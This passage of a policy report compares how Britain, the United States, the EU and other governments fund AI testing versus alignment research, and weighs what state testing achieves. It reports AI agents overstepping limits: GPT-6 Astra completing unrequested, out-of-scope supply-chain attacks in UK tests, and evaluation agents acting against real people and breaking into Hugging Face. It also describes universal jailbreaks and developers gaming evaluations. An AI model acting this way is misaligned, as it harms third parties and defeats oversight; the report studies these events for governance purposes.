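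The NSF's future budget is also much less certain than CAISI's. In April 2026 the President asked Congress to cut it by 55%, to about $3.96 billion, and to concentrate the rest on AI, quantum technology and a few other priorities, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The House proposed $7 billion and the Senate about $8.83 billion. The foundation campaigns for research funding, but its Senate figure matches the committee's own. The budget request alone doesn't show whether a smaller NSF that concentrated on AI would spend more on alignment than it does today or put everything into more capable systems.

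The National AI Research Resource, a pilot since 2024, gives researchers and students access to computing power, data and tools. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June to make it permanent. Obernolte said its purpose was to help people develop "safe and trustworthy AI", and he worried that without it, only large companies could do advanced research. The resource is open to all kinds of AI research, so its cost counts as mixed at best.

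Defence research is the other main source. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk technology for the military, ran a programme called Explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 to make machine-learning systems' decisions easier to understand. A later programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, funded research on defences against inputs designed to fool a model. Both aimed to produce methods, so they fall on the alignment side. But DARPA wanted systems that soldiers could rely on, and much of the work concerned image classifiers and similar tools, which raise different problems from a language model that might deceive its developers. Most people in the field would say that counting all of it as alignment research overstates the American share.

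In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended both alignment research and testing. It called for DARPA to lead a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness, working with CAISI and the NSF. It separately called for an "evaluations ecosystem" with guidelines, testbeds and better measurement science. The proposed DARPA programme is the nearest thing to a federal alignment programme, but it had no budget because only Congress can appropriate money. CAISI's $10 million and the NSF's grants were funded, but the DARPA programme was a recommendation and should not be counted as spending unless an agency can identify the money for it.

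### Canada, Europe and the Asia-Pacific

Canada split its institute between government work and academic research. The country's 2024 budget promised the institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. One part carries out projects that the government chooses, through the National Research Council. The other is a research programme in which scientists propose the projects, run by CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that supports long-term academic research. Alignment research fits best in CIFAR's programme, but the programme also covers other kinds of AI safety work, so counting all its spending as alignment money would overstate alignment's share. The institute also supports alignment research abroad through Britain's Alignment Project.

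The European Union divides the work between a regulator and a research programme. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act for the most general and capable models. It buys much of its testing expertise from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of contracts to help it assess dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Horizon Europe, the EU's general research fund, pays for research on making AI trustworthy, along with work in fields such as medicine and space. As with the NSF, calculating how much goes to alignment would require sorting individual grants. The €9 million covers only one round of contracts and leaves out the AI Office's own staff.

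Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million to set it up. It is also a partner in the Alignment Project, so it gives some money or other support to alignment research, but the amount is unknown.

Japan's AI safety institute is part of a government agency for information technology. In 2024, its position was to do no research of its own. If that still holds, any Japanese public money for alignment research has to come through universities and research funders.

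South Korea put its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory, in November 2024. Its evaluators now have colleagues who build AI systems, which should make it easier to go from finding a fault to working on a fix. The arrangement also makes the institute's spending harder to separate from the laboratory's, since the laboratory can pay for a project that the institute uses.

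Singapore, more than the other governments, started with research. In 2022 it gave S$50 million to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University to develop technology that people can trust, and in 2024 it made the centre its AI safety institute. Because the grant predates that role and also covers other subjects, such as privacy, its annual average would be a misleading estimate of Singapore's spending on AI safety.

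### The budgets side by side

The budgets in the table give little information about how these bodies divide their money between testing and alignment research. "Not published" means that the body is known to give no figure, while a dash means only that no figure is confirmed. Amounts are in their original currencies because converting them would not make the categories more comparable.

| Body | Yearly budget | Testing | Alignment research | Source |
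|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | £66m | Not published | Not published; roughly a tenth to a third | AISI; estimate from the grants |
| CAISI (US) | $10m, plus about $5m in 2026 from a loan | Main activity; – | – | FedScoop; Transformer |
| NSF (US) | $8.75bn for all sciences in 2026 | – | –; one $20m programme from 2023, partly private | Stand Up for Science Foundation; NSF |
| Canadian institute | C$10m on average | – | –; some of CIFAR's stream | Canada's 2024 budget |
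| AI Office and Horizon Europe (EU) | – | About €9m in one round of contracts | – | European Commission |
| Australian institute | –; A$29.9m to set it up | – | –; joined the Alignment Project | Australian government |
| Japanese institute | – | Main activity; – | No research of its own as of 2024 | Araujo and colleagues |
| South Korean institute | – | – | – | – |
| Singapore's institute | –; S$50m for the host centre from 2022 | – | – | Singapore government |

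Comparing CAISI with AISI in this table can easily mislead, because a country may fund alignment research outside its testing institute. Suppose two countries each spend 10 million on testing and 10 million on alignment research. The first gives all 20 million to one institute, which therefore has an alignment share of 50%. The second gives its testing money to a testing centre and its alignment money to a research council, so its testing centre has an alignment share of 0%. A low share at CAISI is therefore poor evidence that the United States neglects alignment research. Assessing that would require counting the NSF's and DARPA's grants as well.

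### Who makes the trade-off

In Britain, AISI's leaders manage both testing and alignment research, and can shift resources between them within the limits that ministers set. If they think the country needs more alignment research, they can move staff, open a grant round or delay a new test range. They also see the test results first, so they can fund research on whatever their evaluators find. But alignment research then competes with work that has deadlines. Grant rounds are easier to delay than tests, because a developer with a model ready for release will not wait a year. One would expect a busy testing body to postpone a programme like AISI's second alignment round, which did not open in 2026.

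In the United States, no single agency head decides how to divide money between testing and alignment research. CAISI's director can't take money from the NSF, and the NSF's reviewers don't decide how many models CAISI tests. They judge a proposal mainly against other scientific proposals. This separation keeps alignment researchers from being drafted into the next urgent evaluation and lets them pursue ideas that the government's testers find unpromising. But a worrying test result may not affect research funding for a long time. If CAISI found that a common safeguard fails, the NSF would still have to write a new call, collect proposals and review them before it could fund work on a better one.

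Congress could in principle weigh testing against alignment research, since the same bill funds CAISI and the NSF and the same senators decide on both. But that bill provides $81.1 billion and also pays for the FBI, NASA and the census. A senator looking for another $10 million for testing has no particular reason to take it from alignment grants, and the NSF's total doesn't show how much goes to them. DARPA's money is in the defence bill, which a different subcommittee writes. Probably nobody has ever chosen the American split, which is mostly the result of separate decisions.

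The White House may be moving closer to that choice. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior officials from CAISI to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. They would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The article uses CAISI's newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Kratsios's office also coordinates science policy across the government, so he could in principle ask whether the testers' findings match what the research agencies are funding, but he could not move appropriated money between them without Congress. Because of his role, Cairncross might instead favour tests for cyberattacks and other immediate threats.

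Canada's arrangement falls between the British and American ones. The government decides how much goes to each stream, and CIFAR chooses the projects within its own. This protects the research budget from the evaluators' day-to-day needs while leaving one government responsible for the balance between the streams. The split should also be easy to report, since the two streams have separate managers. Finding the alignment share would still require breaking down each stream's figure, but that would mean sorting a few dozen projects, while the NSF would have to sort thousands.

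## What does testing give a government?

AISI and CAISI are mainly testing bodies, so most of what Britain and the United States get from them has to come from tests. Supporters of state testing say it lets a government learn about AI without relying on what developers choose to disclose, see models before release, and gain leverage to change what developers do. They also say it gives the government's rules and warnings more legitimacy by basing them on public evidence. Events in 2026 support the first of these four claims better than the other three.

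### The case before there were institutes

Much of the argument is older than the institutes. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) argued that AI kept surprising governments because officials had too little good information about it. The paper proposed that governments measure AI systems continuously, as they already measure inflation and road traffic. Officials would then make better decisions, and they would gain influence because companies would want to do well in a published ranking.

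In 2018 a research project called Gender Shades found that commercial facial recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and others performed unevenly across genders and skin types. The project had no power over IBM beyond publicity, but that was enough to get the company to update its system. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences between demographic groups.

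In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments test AI systems already on the market, with no more access than a standard customer gets. AISI and CAISI have gone well beyond that by testing models before release. They have therefore come to depend on developers' goodwill, which governments would not have needed under the 2021 proposal.

Jack Clark is also a co-founder of Anthropic, and in April 2023 the company asked Congress to fund something similar. Anthropic's *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023) cites Clark's paper and proposes giving NIST's AI work $15 million more and 22 new posts, which would have doubled its staff. NIST had asked for only $5 million more. NIST could use the extra money to build a voluntary testbed where developers would catch risks before release and compare their models with the best available.

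Anthropic stood to gain from its proposal to fund NIST, because independent tests reassure customers and the taxpayer would pay for them. The proposal was also much milder than others under discussion, which included a new regulator and a pause in AI development. Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023) presents NIST funding as a simpler, "shovel-ready" idea, and Clark told a reporter that it didn't "require anything too wild", according to VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*. But the company described measurement as a complement to regulation and denied that it was a panacea. By June 2026 it was proposing that the government should be able to block models that fail tests, according to the consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026). This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic only ever wanted testing as a substitute for rules, though a large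 developer may also cope with strict rules more easily than its smaller rivals.

### Knowledge that developers do not supply

AISI's cyber evaluations are the best evidence for this claim. In most of them, an AI agent has to break into a computer system and find a "flag", a piece of text hidden there. AISI has 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty. It also runs longer exercises on simulated networks. One, called The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours.

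Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level cyber tasks. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

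AISI then put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 through the same exercise, which it completed in 2 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. (The lower figure for Mythos Preview probably reflects a different set of tasks or runs.) Ten attempts each are too few to show which of the two leading models is the better attacker. But the British government learned from the comparison that the jump in ability wasn't limited to Anthropic. It could not easily have learned that from the companies' own reports, because each company chooses its own tests.

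AISI has also measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This estimate is useful to a minister who is thinking of asking a company to hold back a dangerous model, and few developers have a reason to publish it. If the gap stays where it is, a comparable model would be free to download in perhaps half a year.

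A developer's account and a state tester's differ most sharply over GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which sets out the model's safety tests, describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI simulated about 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

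AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were out of scope. Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs. These figures come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

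Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI counted misbehaviour in ordinary coding work while AISI counted completed attacks. A more skilful model will complete more attacks even if it doesn't attempt them more often. The filters in the public version would also have stopped some of the attacks. Still, a minister who had read only the system card would have seen only the more reassuring account.

Governments can get some similar information free from private testing. A security company called Irregular also tested Astra and found that it solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, up from 34 for Sol. OpenAI published that result in its system card. But OpenAI chooses these testers and summarises their findings itself, and private firms usually can't run tests that depend on secret intelligence.

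Testing carries its own risks. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. It resumed most of the work only around 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI released Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber risk.

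### How early, and how much

Access to models before release was a weak point at first. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British think tank, noted reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the pre-release access it had asked for. The institute's *Safety first?* (2024) adds that access, when given, usually meant sending prompts through an ordinary programming interface, without seeing the training data. The researchers also worried about a "bait-and-switch", in which a company submits one version for testing and then sells another that behaves differently.

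Access has improved much since then. By November 2024 AISI had tested 16 models, some of them before release, according to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. By 2026 it was getting versions with the safeguards off, which ordinary customers never see. The US government has also gained good access. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has sections on CAISI's biology and cyber evaluations, and according to Qiaeru's *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), the government was among Astra's first testers.

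How much a tester can learn depends on how much time it gets. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes three levels of testing. Automated question sets take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up something worrying, AISI spends another week or two trying harder to draw out the ability by hand. The deepest tests use teams of experts, and sometimes studies with human volunteers, and take several weeks. A developer that hands over a model ten days before launch therefore leaves no time for the deepest tests before release, even if the quick ones find something worrying. Without a legal deadline, the developer decides how much time testers get.

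Developers also give early access to testers outside government. OpenAI gave it to Irregular, the biosecurity group SecureBio and four private firms that attacked Astra's safeguards. This suggests that developers open their models to testers they find useful. AISI seems to accept this, since it has described being a "constructive partner" to developers as one of its purposes. The arrangement lasts only as long as both sides benefit and no other government interferes. The White House's reported request to the two companies showed that such interference is possible.

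### Leverage over single flaws

The clearest cases of government testing changing what a developer does involve jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many kinds of forbidden request without being redesigned. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. AISI still found some in every round of testing before launch, a few of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent. These jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as finding a vulnerability and writing code to exploit it.

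That result is a strong argument for outside testers. OpenAI had every reason to find these flaws itself and had spent heavily on looking.

Penligent reports that OpenAI then reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks it had received before release, though AISI expected further work to find similar ones. OpenAI may therefore have fixed everything AISI reported in time for GPT-5.6, but the only evidence is OpenAI's own word. Transformer reports that Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable also credits AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities. Neither account gives a total, so we can't calculate what proportion of AISI's findings the developers fixed.

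A better test of a fix is whether it lasts into the next model. When OpenAI tried previously reported cyber jailbreaks on Astra, none led to a working exploit on its benchmark. On a fixed set of cyber attacks, Astra refused to help 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. Much of the gain presumably comes from OpenAI's own training methods. AISI's part was to supply some of the attacks, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much difference they made.

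Testing gives a government real leverage over developers, but only for small changes. Fixing a reported jailbreak costs a developer little and spares it embarrassment. Delaying a model costs far more, and there seems to be no public case of an AISI result stopping a release.

AISI's capability scores are even harder to trace to anyone's decisions. Whittlestone and Clark hoped that a government which saw offensive uses of AI advancing faster than defensive ones would put more money into defence. Britain's October 2026 Budget funded cyber defence and a unit for incidents with rogue agents, which fits what AISI had been finding. But by then ministers had plenty of other reasons to fund them, including a summer of well-publicised incidents at the AI companies.

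### A decision made without the testers

In 2026 the US government showed that it has far more power over developers than Britain does. It used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Its testing centre had little to do with either decision. Most of what the public knows about these events comes from Transformer, which relies partly on unnamed sources and partly on other outlets' reporting.

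The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable. Transformer describes the process in practice as a struggle between people with influence over the president, including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the former AI adviser David Sacks. CAISI appears to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Fall later held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed Commerce to work on reopening access with Anthropic, which brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July.

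The administration had already been weakening CAISI for months. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as the centre's head four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models.

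CAISI kept testing throughout. Its staff may well have understood Mythos better than anyone else in the government, but the people who decided on the release didn't have to consult them. The United States had power over a release and a capable team of testers, but very little connected the testers' work to the decision.

### Money, law or political backing?

Transformer found several vulnerabilities credited to AISI in the OpenAI and Anthropic cards and none credited to CAISI. AISI's larger budget and staff could easily explain this difference, since more people can run more attacks. But a difference in budget can't explain the removal of a director or a ban on publishing, because a centre with ten times the budget would have been just as exposed to both.

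Legal authority, in the sense of the power to regulate, doesn't explain the difference either, because AISI has none. It also lacks the statutory basis that ministers promised. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing for the sake of its "power and independence". In August 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute was still setting out what a bill should contain, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no bill on the most advanced models.

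The government listens to AISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in 2025, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers who hear from AISI staff every week are more likely to use AISI's results and to notice if someone tries to stop it from publishing.

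Political backing is probably the best explanation, but two cases are too few to confirm it, and AISI has worked in easier circumstances. As far as outsiders know, no British government has had to decide whether to take a leading model off the market while several cabinet members and the company's investors pressed for different outcomes. If one did, AISI might also have little influence on the decision.

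Under the bills in Congress, an increase from $10 million to $20 million would pay for more tests, but it wouldn't oblige anyone to read the results. Writing CAISI's duties into law would increase its influence more, because an administration would find it harder to take them away. Transformer makes a similar case. Even then, CAISI's tests could affect a decision like the one on Mythos only if the law specified who must consult CAISI and when.

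### Testing with the law behind it

The European Union has gone furthest towards giving its testers legal power. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It may do so if a developer's documents aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It can ask for access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

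If the evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to put mitigations in place. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, developers can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include refusing evaluators access. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million for turning the Commission's evaluators away, while a company that refuses AISI risks some bad publicity.

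The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing means little without the power to block a release, which medicines regulators have. It would find testing under the AI Act too weak, because the Act doesn't make developers wait for the Commission's approval before they put a model on the market. The Commission may therefore be testing something that millions of people already use. A developer could also respond to heavy demands by keeping a model out of Europe.

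The Commission also needs people who can run the tests. It relies on contractors, whereas AISI has spent three years building a team. A right to inspect source code is of little use if nobody is free to read it. By November 2026 the powers were about three months old, too short a time to judge how the Commission will use them.

Some supporters of state testing would rather it stayed voluntary. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from the early months of the second Trump administration, counts the American institute's lack of regulatory powers in its favour, because this removes most of the author's worries about how such a body might behave. Voluntary testing may also reveal more. A developer that lets AISI repeatedly attack an unfinished model exposes weaknesses that a regulator could fine it for, so the company's lawyers might advise it to show a regulator much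 less.

On balance, the case for legal powers looks stronger, mainly because the developers a government most needs to examine have the least reason to volunteer for testing. These are the developers that test badly or have something to hide. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, already test their models extensively and seem willing to let others do so.

### When a developer stops itself

Developers may not need a government to stop them from releasing a model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). No regulator is known to have ordered this, and no developer is known to have taken as big a step because of an AISI result.

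A company's tests might matter more than a government's. OpenAI can read its models' reasoning and run them for as long as it likes. Its experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser, and after 29 hours it broke a build that lacked some protections. Breaking the official release took another 12 hours. OpenAI also has strong reasons to be careful. In July 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI tightened its controls as a result. If developers find the worst problems first and act on them, a government may gain almost no leverage from its testing budget.

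AISI published its findings on Astra on 28 September, the day the news about GPT-6.1 came out, and they concerned the same weakness, attacking targets outside the model's scope. The reports attribute the decision to internal tests, and the shared date is not evidence that AISI influenced it.

The better answer to this objection is that one case of restraint is little evidence of what a company will do next time. A few weeks earlier, on the recommendation of an internal advisory group, OpenAI's leadership had decided that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a public launch. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result, with a great deal of revenue depending on the answer. Outsiders also hear only about the models that a developer's tests catch. If those tests miss something, as OpenAI's automated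 search missed the jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, somebody else has to test the model to find it.

The shelving does show a limit of pre-deployment testing, though. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. A government that tests models shortly before their public release is too late to prevent accidents of that kind. It would need access during development.

### Whose evidence is it?

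State testing should also make it easier to write good rules. Hyperdimensional gives the example of a hospital that wants an AI system to update patient records. Its state regulator tells it to use AI responsibly and to write a report on how it will do so, because neither the regulator nor the hospital can define "responsibly" in measurable terms. Colorado's AI law, SB 205, works much like this. With a good test, the regulator could set a minimum score and the hospital could check whether a product meets it.

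AISI's tests are built to measure what a model can do at its most dangerous. The Ada Lovelace Institute objects that the results reveal very little about whether a particular product is safe where people use it. AISI doesn't claim otherwise, and has called the science too young for certification. A government can therefore use AISI's results to support a warning, but citing them to reassure the public would be a misuse.

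The public also sees only part of the evidence, because AISI withholds results that would help attackers. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that at one point AISI had evaluated 22 models but published detailed results for only two, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had not named the others. Across the 22 models, it had recorded 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, a success rate of about 3%. Every model's safeguards had failed at least once. These totals are a useful warning about the industry, but they don't help a buyer choose between products.

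AISI was more open in 2026, when it published named results for Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Astra, and an account of its own August accident. Developers can still dispute what the results mean. Raconteur reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both complained that the British and American institutes test in different ways. A company with a bad result in one country can therefore point to the other country's tests.

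In the United States, the ban on publishing has removed most of this benefit of the tests but not their cost. On 1 September 2026 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said "we trust Anthropic", because the company had done what the government asked. Two days later a senior Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a "supply chain risk", a label it received in March for refusing to let its models serve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, as Qiaeru recounts. Both men were judging the company's conduct, and neither seems to have relied on how its models behave. If CAISI had evidence about the models' behaviour, outsiders couldn't use it to check either statement.

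## Is it worth measuring a risk that nobody can yet reduce?

Measuring a risk that nobody can yet reduce is worthwhile if the test catches most dangerous models and somebody will stop or delay those models because of the results. Otherwise, a government mostly learns more about a danger it does not prevent. Critics of state testing think this is what governments have paid for so far. They are partly right, and a small calculation helps show where.

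### The case against paying for tests

The harshest critic is an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. In *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, he names AISI, Apollo Research and METR, a Californian nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. He opposes further investment in their testing and thinks it plausible that the work should stop altogether.

He notes that Apollo's own account of how its tests make the world safer assumes that regulations will require outside audits, and action when an audit finds something worrying. "There is no such regulation," he writes. As far as he knows, no outside test has ever forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. He concludes that tests are of little use until the law forbids dangerous capabilities, and that they draw people and money away from the effort to pass such a law.

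He also objects to making outsiders prove that a model is dangerous, because the company can carry on until they succeed. He would instead make the company prove that its research is safe before going ahead, because leading experts, who disagree about almost everything else, have warned of human extinction. AISI says that it doesn't aim to designate any system as safe, so passing its tests does very little to prove that a model is safe.

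His last complaint is that testers depend on the companies, which decide who gets access, when, and on what confidentiality terms. METR's chief executive once told an interviewer that she wouldn't call its work up to then "meaningful oversight". Confidentiality agreements had given her staff no formal permission to alert anyone if they found something concerning.

Other critics are milder. Araujo and colleagues report the view that institutes built around evaluations rely on methods that companies can game, and that a friendly voluntary arrangement may make governments less willing to regulate. They also worry about duplication. Most institutes run general tests that aren't specific to their own country, so each new institute probably adds less than the one before. For example, a seventh government that measures the same model's hacking ability is paying for results it could have got from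 the first six.

The Ada Lovelace Institute says developers can game evaluations by training a model on the questions evaluators will use, or by choosing evaluations they expect it to pass. The institute still wants governments to invest in better evaluations, alongside the power to block a release, according to UKAuthority's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges evaluations of advanced AI*. That power would also cost money. The institute estimates that established safety regulators typically need more than £100 million a year, well above AISI's £66 million.

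In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) worries that much of the work on AI safety tests follows the logic "Something must be done. This is something. Therefore this must be done." He asks what response a proposed test should trigger, and thinks people who can't answer would often do better to work that out first. But he still favours funding talented people to build tests.

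A commenter on the forum thread *What's the deal with evals* guesses that funders spend too much on measurement because they like having something concrete to point to, whereas theoretical research may produce nothing visible. AI companies also welcome tests, so a funder who pays for them stays on good terms with everyone. The commenter admits to psychoanalysing funders, but the guess fits ministers fairly well, since they have to account for their spending within a few years.

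Together, these complaints make a serious case against spending on measurement. A government might pay to learn that a model is dangerous when it cannot legally stop the release and nobody knows how to make the model safe. If the developer then launches the model on schedule, the measurement has changed nothing. It may even have done harm, if voters now believe that someone is managing the risk. Spending the money on the search for a remedy would at least have had some chance of lowering the risk.

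None of the critics fully makes the case that alignment research would reduce more risk than testing. The ControlAI adviser wants the money spent on campaigning, the Ada Lovelace Institute wants legal powers, and Ngo wants better tests. The case for alignment research depends on whether money can buy fixes at all.

Several commenters on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* replied to the adviser's claim about regulation. One listed existing laws, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The European Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model comes closest to what the adviser says is missing, but it is only a few months old.

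Another reader called good regulation a chicken-and-egg problem, because it is hard to pass a rule before anyone has worked out the technical details of applying it. Congress, for example, tightened American drug law over decades. In 1962, after a public outcry, it finally required manufacturers to prove that a drug was both safe and effective before selling it. On this view, tests are worth funding before a law requires them, because a government can then make them compulsory as soon as the public demands it.

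That seems plausible for Britain. The American record in 2026 is less encouraging, since the government blocked a leading model while giving little attention to its existing testers.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer's new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it yields 10 if it is safe and −90 if it is dangerous, and holding it back yields 0. The government can buy a test, a fix or both. The test always tells a dangerous model from a safe one and, for simplicity, is free to use. The fix costs 2 per use, works on half of dangerous models and does nothing to safe ones.

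Suppose the government can stop a release. With neither tool, releasing a model is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 on average, so the government blocks every release and gets 0. With the test, it can release only the safe models, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average per model.

The fix alone is worth 0 to this government. Applying it to every model cuts the chance of danger from 20% to 10%, but releasing is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 − 2 = −2, so holding every model back is still better.

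With both tools, the government tests the model and releases it if it is safe, which contributes 8 as before. If the model is dangerous, the government pays 2 for a fix and tests again. Half the time the fix works and the release yields 10; otherwise the government holds the model. Each dangerous model is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 on average. A fifth of models are dangerous, so this adds 0.6 and brings the total to 8.6.

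The extra 0.6 depends entirely on the second test. Without it, the government would have a repaired model with an even chance of still being dangerous, and releasing it would lose 40 on average. The government would have to hold the model anyway, and would have wasted the cost of the fix. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) makes the general point that finding out whether an alignment technique has worked is as important as developing it, and is a job for evaluation.

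Now suppose the government cannot stop a release and the developer releases everything. The average outcome starts at −10. The test changes nothing, so it is worth 0. Applying the fix to every model raises the average to −2, a gain of 8.

With both tools, this government applies the fix only to dangerous models. Safe models contribute 8 to the average outcome. Each dangerous model costs 2 to fix and then yields 10 or −90 with equal probability, an average of −42 after the cost of the fix. Dangerous models are a fifth of the total, so they contribute −8.4. The average outcome is therefore −0.4, a gain of 9.6. The test adds 1.6 to the value of the fix by saving 2 on each of the 80% of models that don't need it. Testing again after the fix would add nothing, because the developer releases the model whatever the result.

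| Gain compared with having neither tool | Government can stop a release | Government cannot stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 8 | 0 |
| Fix alone | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 8.6 | 9.6 |

So the critics are right about a government that has neither a fix nor any power over releases, but wrong about one that can stop a release. The value of zero for the fix holds only if it works on no more than 60% of dangerous models. Above that, a government that can stop releases would gain by applying the fix to every model and releasing them all untested.

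### Influence short of a veto

Most governments fall between these two cases. A British test result might persuade a developer to hold a model back, but it can't force one to. A fifth of models are dangerous and releasing one causes a loss of 90, so if the result persuades the developer with probability *q*, the test is worth 0.2 × 90 × *q* = 18*q*. That exceeds the fix's 8 when *q* is above about 44%. There is no public record of AISI stopping a release, which suggests that *q* is low when a whole launch is at stake. Developers are much more likely to act on a test that finds a single jailbreak, because they can patch it easily.

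The developer may also refuse the fix if it makes the model slower or less useful. If the developer uses the fix with probability *a*, it is worth 8*a*. *Building technology to drive AI governance* bases its main argument on this problem. Its author works at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that builds evaluation tools. The paper argues that safety research inside a company does little to change the company's incentives, so commercial pressure decides whether anyone uses the results, and that measurement can change those incentives.

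The essay's best example is methane. Oil and gas companies leaked huge amounts of it until infrared imaging from space showed where the leaks were and who was responsible. Operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and the EU requires satellite-verified standards for fossil fuel imports. Fuel economy is similar. Once regulators had a machine that could simulate the resistance of a road, they could measure every car the same way, set standards, and give carmakers a figure to advertise. The essay favors public scores for flattery and deception in AI models that would work like this.

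Transluce would benefit if governments agreed. Methane was an easier case than AI in one important way, because operators already knew how to mend a leaking pipe. The people who measure methane also want their data to lead to lower emissions. *How Harvard is Tackling Methane Emissions to Combat Climate Change* (Pasquini, 2024) quotes Steven Wofsy, a scientist on a satellite project, as saying that "we fail" if the project's data "doesn't affect methane emissions".

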